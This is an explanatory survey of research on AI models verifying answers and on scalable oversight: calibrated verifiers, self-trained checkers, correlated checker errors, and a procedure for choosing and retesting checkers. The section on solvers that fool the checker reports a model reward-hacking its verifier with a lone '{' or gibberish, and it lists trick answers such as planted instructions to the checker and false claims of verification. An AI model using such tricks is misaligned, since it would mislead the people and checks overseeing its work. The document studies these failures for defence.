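The simplest reward gives a point for each correct verdict, regardless of the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues wanted scores that also showed that confidence, so they trained Qwen3-8B as an "Explanatory Verifier". It reads two solutions to a problem, explains its assessment of them, and rates each one from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right).

The training software turns a rating v into a probability,

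p = 0.1 + 0.08v,

and the reward is log p for a right solution or log(1 − p) for a wrong one. A rating of 10 earns −0.11 if the solution is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 earns −0.69 either way. The model does best when p matches its real chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time about solutions of a certain kind, the best rating for them is 7.5.

Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave most solutions a 10, though only about half of those were right. Afterward it used more of the scale, and solutions with higher ratings were more often right. It also became better at recognizing when both solutions were wrong. Majority voting can't recognize this. Garg and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B failed a problem in all 16 attempts, it tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

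The model solved problems about as well after the training as before. Its accuracy went from 77% to 78% on the 2024 AIME and from 66% to 68% on the 2025 AIME. Two contests of 30 problems are too few to rule out a small loss, but the results are still good evidence that a reasoning model can learn to judge without getting much worse at solving problems.

The verifier also worked on solutions from a larger model. When Qwen3-32B made further attempts only if the verifier rated the existing ones as wrong, it reached 77% on the 2025 AIME with three quarters of the tokens that majority voting needed. The verifier's written comments were less useful to the model they came from. When Qwen3-8B wrote a final answer using the comments on two earlier attempts, its accuracy on the same contest rose by only one point. GPT-OSS-20B improved by six points using comments on the same kind of attempts.

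Graded rewards can also make a model's ratings too cautious. When Garg and colleagues added programming tasks, the ratings began to cluster around 5, the safe choice when a model is unsure. To counter this, they allowed longer replies and removed the hardest problems. *V₁* (2026), which trains one model to solve problems and compare its own solutions at the same time, instead gives credit only for scores close to the correct end of the scale. This forces the model to give decisive scores, but presumably makes them less useful as a measure of doubt.

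*V₁* also trains on a pair of solutions only if at least one is right. Without this rule, a model that writes the solutions it checks might earn easy rewards by writing obviously wrong ones. With these safeguards, the model became a better solver than one trained only to solve.

### Learning from a reference solution

None of these rewards identifies where a solution went wrong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get that information from the model itself, because a model that misses an error may find it when it can compare the work with a correct solution.

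In their method, the model reads a problem and an attempted solution, then writes a review that ends in a verdict. The same model also reads a second prompt that includes the reference solution. For each word of the review, the software compares the probabilities that the model assigns with and without the reference, and training moves the probabilities without the reference toward those with it. There is also a reward for a correct verdict:

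total loss = difference between the two sets of probabilities + λ × verdict loss.

After training, the checker works without a reference.

This resembles the way Zhang and colleagues produced their training reviews, but their verifier learned by copying finished reviews. Wu and Raghunathan also tried copying, and it didn't help. They suspect that a model trained on reviews it wouldn't have written has trouble when it writes its own. Training a model on its own attempts caused less forgetting in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, so the method may also do less harm to the model's other abilities, though nobody has tested this.

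To test their checker, Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B solve a problem, receive a review and revise its solution, for up to 20 rounds. They used two groups of about 150 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B had solved the problems in one group less than 20% of the time and had failed all 32 attempts at each problem in the other. They ran a similar test on science questions.

| Problems | No checker | Untrained checker | Trained checker | Qwen3-32B, no checker |
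|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rarely solved | – | 20.6% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Mathematics, never solved | – | – | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Science, rarely solved | 11.5% | 11.4% | 42.4% | 25.1% |
| Science, never solved | 1.5% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

Rewarding only correct verdicts improved the mathematics results slightly. Adding a reward from GPT-5.2, which graded the quality of the reviews, had little effect. A trained checker with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as the one with 8 billion, scoring 26.4% on the rarely solved mathematics problems.

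These scores depend on the verdicts, the advice in the reviews, and the solver's ability to use that advice. To isolate the effect of the advice, Wu and Raghunathan told the solver truthfully whether each attempt was right. Adding the untrained checker's comments improved accuracy on the rarely solved problems by 5.2 points, and the trained checker's comments improved it by another 3.2. Training also improved the verdicts. When both checkers accepted solutions to the same share of problems, three to five times as many of the trained checker's acceptances were right.

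In one comparison, they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems until it stopped improving. This specialist got slightly better results when it checked its own work than when the original Qwen3-8B checked it, so the training had not made it noticeably worse at checking its own work, at least for the purpose of revising it. Results improved much more when they trained a copy of the specialist as a checker.

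The specialist can also learn from the checker's reviews. Wu and Raghunathan continued the specialist's training with the checker reviewing its solutions, and rewarded it when the revised solution was right. Its first-attempt accuracy on the rarely solved problems, without the checker, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Continuing the ordinary training instead produced no gain.

Most of that improvement seems to come from practice at revising rather than from the trained checker. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained checker, and to 29.8% when the specialist reviewed its own work without training in checking. The trained checker made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without.

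The main experiments use separate copies of the model as checker and solver, and the paper doesn't report how well the checker still solves problems. This hardly matters to someone who can run two copies, but it means the method hasn't yet been shown to produce a single model with both skills.

### Specialists in judging

Training a model on a field's material can also make it a better judge if the training consists of judging. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025), researchers at Thomson Reuters, studied reward models, which learn to score answers. They trained two, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and legal data. Llama models answered each multiple-choice question from five legal tests up to 16 times, and a reward model picked the answer whose reasoning it scored highest.

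The legal reward models matched or beat the general ones. This is consistent with many specialists being poor checkers, because those specialists were trained to write solutions, while the legal reward models were trained to score answers.

The benefit of the legal data itself is uncertain. The 8-billion-parameter legal model had hardly any advantage over a general model of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter legal model was clearly better, but the largest general model of the same type had only 27 billion parameters, so size could explain much of the legal model's lead.

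The gains over majority voting were modest. When the larger legal model chose the answer, accuracy rose by 4.5% in relative terms for a 3-billion-parameter solver, 2.2% for an 8-billion one and 1.2% for a 70-billion one. The largest solver improved most on a test with 32 options per question, where its accuracy rose by about a tenth. Accuracy there was only around 20%, so the gain was about two percentage points. Multiple-choice questions also have a fixed answer, which legal advice often doesn't, so we can infer little from the study about whether a reward model could find the flaw in a contract or a brief.

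### Solvers that learn to fool the checker

A checker that does well on a fixed set of answers may fail once a solver trains against it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to compare answers with a reference. On difficult cases, the fine-tuned model accepted 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. They then used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and the fine-tuned checker then judged those the program had rejected.

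After about 450 rounds of training, the solver's rewards suddenly jumped. GPT-4o's judgments of a sample of its answers showed no matching improvement, and the training soon collapsed. The solver had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted. When Huang and colleagues used the same checker without fine-tuning, the training stayed stable, and the solver reached 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when rewards came only from the program.

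They then tested checkers with 13 kinds of trick answer to 471 problems. Some answers contained an empty symbol or gibberish, and others included a claim that the answer was correct or instructions to the checker. The table shows how often each trick worked on four of the models.

| Trick answer | Generalist, Qwen2.5-7B | Specialist, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-1.5B, original | R1-Distill-1.5B, fine-tuned to check |
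|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening that vouches for the answer | 1.9% | 30.2% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Claim to have verified the answer | 7.6% | 61.6% | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbol | 8.3% | 29.7% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 0.0% | 9.8% | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Web or text formatting | 11.5% | 18.7% | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Instructions to the checker | 0.2% | 35.2% | 5.3% | 16.1% |

Fine-tuning the small checker made it easier to fool in five of these six ways, but the changes don't fully explain the collapse. The original checker was nearly as easy to fool with an empty symbol and easier to fool with gibberish, yet no solver exploited it. There was only one training run for each checker, so chance may have determined which solver found a trick that worked.

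The mathematics specialist and the generalist were almost equally good at matching ordinary responses to a reference answer. But the specialist was eight times as likely to accept a bare claim that the answer had been checked, and it obeyed planted instructions in about a third of cases, while the generalist almost never did. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern. As with other comparisons of finished Qwen models, the cause could be any part of their later training. A test made only of honest answers would have missed the difference, so anyone who plans to use a specialist as a source of rewards should also test it on some trick answers.

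### Rejecting too much, and weak transfer

The checkers that best resisted these tricks belong to the xVerify family. The six tricks in the table led to errors in two of its models about 1% of the time or less. These models give a verdict without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a misleading answer to disrupt.

The same family can be too strict. Li and colleagues tested four xVerify models in *VerifyBench*, on long responses to expert-level science and mathematics questions. In mathematics, the three larger models judged 81% to 83% of answers correctly, but all four accepted only 54% to 65% of the correct answers. Qwen3-14B, a generalist that reasons before deciding, accepted 80% of them and judged 85% of all answers correctly. A strict checker may suit someone who wants few wrong answers to get through, but using these models' verdicts as training rewards would penalize a solver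 for more than a third of its correct mathematics answers.

Combining checkers can help, depending on the order in which they run. Li and colleagues recommend using a generalist to filter out the worst answers and a specialized checker to make the final decision. This should reduce false acceptances, but it can't recover any right answer that the specialized checker rejects. Huang and colleagues instead had a model reconsider only the answers that the program had rejected. This recovered about three more right answers in every hundred, and more than 98% of all accepted answers were still right.

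The xVerify models accepted 92% to 97% of right answers in chemistry and physics, far more than in mathematics. Li and colleagues see this as a limit on how well checkers generalize from one field to another. Qwen3-14B also accepted fewer right answers in mathematics than in the sciences, so some of the gap must come from mathematics being harder to check. But the gap for Qwen3-14B was much smaller.

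In the legal study, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on mathematics was consistently worse at guiding legal answers than one of similar size trained on several fields, including law. A 72-billion-parameter version of the mathematics model did much better, improving on majority voting by 4% for the smallest solver, so a larger checker can partly make up for training in the wrong field. Wu and Raghunathan found large gains in science, but they applied their whole training recipe to science problems instead of reusing the mathematics checker, so those gains don't show that checking skills transfer.

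## Whether to let a specialist oversee its own work

A hospital that uses a specialist model to write diagnoses can have a doctor read each one. This stops working when there are too many diagnoses to read, or when the work is too advanced for the reviewers to judge. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems in these cases "scalable oversight", and most of their proposals have models check other models.

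*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes several such proposals. In critique, a model points out possible flaws, and a person only has to decide whether each one is real. In debate, two models argue about an answer in front of a judge. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model has to justify its answers in a way that a weaker but trusted model can check.

All of these require an available checker that can, perhaps with help, recognize the errors of the strongest model producing the work. That requirement fails if skill at producing work grows faster than skill at checking it. Daily use would not reveal the failure, because an error that every checker misses looks the same as sound work.

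In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI distinguished between producing an answer, recognizing that an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. They trained models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. But their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. This matters for oversight because a person who can't follow a proof can do little with the word "incorrect" alone, but can often confirm that step 12 divides by zero.

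A judge can also reject flawed work for a bad reason. According to Recchia and colleagues, most studies of oversight methods record only whether the judge's verdict was right. Their test sets include experts' descriptions of the errors, so they can also score whether a model found the same flaw as the expert. One set of programming examples consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The collection covers medicine, mathematics, science and code, and includes 40 solutions in American law. They tested only general models, but someone could run the same tests on a medical or coding specialist.

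### When the solver improves and the checker doesn't

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers and looked separately at problem difficulty and solver strength. Harder problems mainly led checkers to reject more correct answers, while the share of errors they caught showed no clear trend. A likely reason is that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems.

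The solver's strength, by contrast, made little difference to how often checkers accepted right answers, but a large difference to how often they caught wrong ones. On mathematics problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the examples Zhou and colleagues looked at, weak solvers contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

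Some of that drop may have other causes. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family. A strong solver also makes few errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong may be right answers that the labeling program misread. But nearly every checker in the study showed the same pattern, including those from other families.

At these rates, a much better solver can leave almost as many undetected errors as a worse one. Suppose the weaker solver gets 40 of 100 problems wrong and the stronger one 15. The checker passes about 13 of the weaker solver's wrong answers (32% of 40) and about 12 of the stronger one's (83% of 15). It catches 27 of the weaker solver's errors but only two or three of the stronger one's. Someone who judged the system by how often the checker flagged an answer would therefore think errors had nearly disappeared.

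Paying for a stronger checker doesn't always help. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was largest on problems of medium difficulty and on answers from weak or middling solvers. On very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong solvers, neither helped much, so they were about equally useful. These models are old, and a current checker would probably catch more of the same errors, but current solvers have also improved.

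A deployer could instead choose a slightly weaker solver whose errors are easier to catch. On moderately difficult mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

### What different checkers miss

Someone deploying a specialist usually has four options for checking its work.

| Checker | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
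|---|---|---|
| The specialist itself | Mistakes that come from its own false beliefs, or that sound like its usual reasoning | A second run of the same model |
| A relative, such as a generalist from the same base model | False beliefs that both models got from the same pretraining | Running a second model |
| A model from another family | Errors that are convincing to any model, and details of the field that it never learned | A second supplier, and perhaps sending confidential work outside |
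| An external test, such as a proof checker or unit tests | Anything that the test doesn't cover | Writing the test, where one is possible at all |

The case against letting a specialist oversee its own work is already fairly strong. The medical models that Jin and colleagues tested were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, and the Qwen models that Lu and colleagues tested accepted more of their own errors after post-training.

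There is less evidence about checking by models related to the specialist. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They built oracles from two versions of OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that each oracle was poor at detecting the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret words. Reading a model's internal activity is a different task from checking its work, but a generalist built from the specialist's base model could plausibly miss anything the two have in common in a similar way.

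Switching to a checker from another model family doesn't help if that checker is weak. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, 23% of which Qwen3-8B had answered correctly. The checkers saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. The table converts some of the published results into shares of wrong and right answers.

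| Checker | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer alone | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the solver itself) | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B (a relative) | 75% | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (another family) | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o (another family) | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
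| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (another family) | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted more of the wrong answers than Qwen3-8B itself did. GPT-4o and Claude were much better, presumably because they know more facts.

Seeing the solver's reasoning made the three weaker checkers more lenient. It helped Claude catch nearly all the errors, but Claude then also rejected 44% of the right answers. When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger solver, every checker became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading the reasoning. The decision to show a checker the specialist's reasoning should therefore be based on testing.

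External tests are useful because their results don't depend on any model's beliefs. Lean will reject an invalid formal proof however convincing it sounds. But Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement of the theorem. If the translation from English drops a condition, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Someone still has to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Similarly, a program can pass all its unit tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Most clinical and legal work has no such test, and by the time a patient's later course shows that a diagnosis was wrong, it may be too late to help.

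### When two checkers miss the same errors

Adding a second checker seems like an easy way to catch more errors. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss an error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

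share of errors that both miss = m² + r m(1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.5, the two checkers would miss 12%. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, 40 would get past both checkers if r were 0, 120 if it were 0.5, and 200 if it were 1.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better one to add. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. Adding a second that misses 35%, independently of the first, lowers the share of errors that both miss to 7%. Adding one that misses 15% lowers that share only to 15% if the first checker also misses all of those errors.

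Even unrelated models are unlikely to miss errors fully independently of each other, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. If half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two checkers misses 5% of the obvious ones and 35% of the subtle ones, each misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checkers will miss 6.25% of all errors, rather than the 4% expected under full independence.

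A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker rejects 10% of right answers and either can block an answer, the pair will reject 19% of right answers when their mistakes are independent. If the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds fewer false alarms but also catches fewer of the errors the first one missed.

Research from 2025 suggests that the errors of capable models are becoming more alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The overlap grew as models became more capable, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they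 gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Most of this evidence comes from models answering test questions rather than checking finished work, and it predates the current models. Two models that give the same wrong answer to a problem could still notice different things when reading someone else's solution. But if a checker judges a solution by solving the problem again, any mistakes it makes will carry over into its verdict. The trend is therefore a reason to measure how much two checkers' errors overlap before relying on both.

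### Self-checking in olympiad mathematics

Pandit and colleagues tested self-checking on work that few people can judge quickly. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads, most of them proofs or other open-ended tasks. Experts marked every step in 200 of the solutions, which took more than 500 hours. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

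GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps, Gemini 83.4% and Claude 70.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, reached 78.1%, so a deployer who can't send work to an outside company still has a reasonable option.

A process reward model built from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter mathematics specialist was much worse at finding the first wrong step on harder problems than on *ProcessBench*, where its score was 78.3. On the harder problems it scored 37.3, while the matching generalist, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 16.4. This suggests that the training in checking carried over to harder problems, but not well enough to rely on.

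Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so at least part of the difficulty must come from the errors themselves and not from favoritism. Claude accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them, so it was of little use for checking the two stronger models.

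Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that each model wrote correctly with the share of its own steps that it later judged accurately. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as strong as the solver. But a model that accepted every step would score the same on both measures, because it would be right about each correct step and wrong about each incorrect one. A model needs to catch only one error, with no false alarms, to score higher at judging than at writing, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether self-checking is good enough to use.

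Longer reasoning improved the checkers more than repeated attempts did. Raising GPT-OSS-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right and wrong steps from 61.5 to 74.6. The same change improved the smaller GPT-OSS-20B by a similar amount, from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest setting hardly helped.

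### Judging research without an answer key

Research plans are harder to judge than Olympiad solutions, where experts can agree on which steps are wrong. Developers would like models to do more of this judging as AI takes over more of the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

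Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Scores from researchers outside that discussion matched the researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With only 92 pairs, guessing could easily score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

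The models' poor performance may come partly from how the test presents the proposals. Each proposal answers a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, so that is about three more correct choices. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

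The human judgments are uncertain too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points whenever its verdict differed from theirs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, with labels from the reviewers of a major conference, which would at least reduce the role of chance.

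Models do much better at some of the productive parts of research. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments, where the baseline for each task was the best attempt by at least two human experts. Together with the results from *TASTE*, these results suggest that models are better at producing research work than at judging it. But the benchmarks use different tasks and standards. A fair comparison would have the same model design experiments and then judge other people's designs.

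Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that let such a model choose between its own draft and an employee's would sometimes reject the better one. To find out whether the models are biased toward their own work or have a taste that many models share, a tester would have to ask a model from another family to make the same choices.

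None of these studies of research judgment compares a specialist with a matched generalist, so they can't show whether specialist training makes a model's judgment worse. Their results are still a reason not to assume that a capable model can judge its own work.

### How to choose a checker and when to retest it

A deployer can settle most of these questions by testing candidates on the specialist's own work:

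1. Decide how many errors can get through and how many false alarms the staff can handle. A clinic might accept false alarms on 20% of good answers if the checker misses fewer than 5% of bad ones.
2. Use an external test wherever one exists, and have a person confirm that it tests the right thing.
3. Collect recent work by the specialist and have experts mark it without seeing any model's verdict. Continue until there are about 200 wrong answers and as many right ones. With 200 wrong answers, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of about four points either way.
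4. Have the specialist, a generalist from the same base model and a strong model from another family judge all of this work. Deal with unreadable verdicts first, then try each checker with and without the specialist's reasoning.
5. For each checker and each pair of checkers, count the wrong answers that get through and the right answers that don't. Choose the cheapest arrangement that stays within the limits, allowing for the margin of error.
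6. Check the choice on new work, since the best of several candidates will usually have had some luck. If a solver will train against the checker's verdicts, include trick answers as well.
7. If nothing stays within the limits, keep a qualified person reading every answer, or don't use the specialist for that work.

A specialist can still check its own work under this procedure. If it catches enough of its own errors, it can be the only checker. More often it will be useful as a first filter, because its rejection of its own answer is worth taking seriously even if its approval means little. This filter takes little compute and sends back the work it rejects, and another checker decides whether to approve the rest.

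People should also keep reading a random sample of the approved work, because a checker's misses don't show up anywhere else. If experts read 300 approved answers and find no errors, the error rate among all approved answers is probably below 1%. If they find several errors, they can add them to the test set, where they are especially useful because the current checker missed them.

The right retest depends on what changed. After an update to the checker, its prompt or its reasoning settings, the deployer can rerun the checker on the old set of marked answers, and any clear difference in the results must come from the change. After an update to the specialist, experts have to mark a new batch of its work, because a separate checker would give much the same verdicts on the old answers even if the specialist now makes errors that are harder to catch. If the specialist checks itself, an update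 changes both the work and the checker, so the deployer needs both tests.

New marking is also needed when the work changes, for instance when a hospital starts using the specialist in another department or when clinical guidelines are revised. Some of the old labels may then be wrong. Companies that host models can update them without much notice. A deployer who relies on a hosted checker should keep using the same version where possible, and otherwise regularly retest it on the old set.
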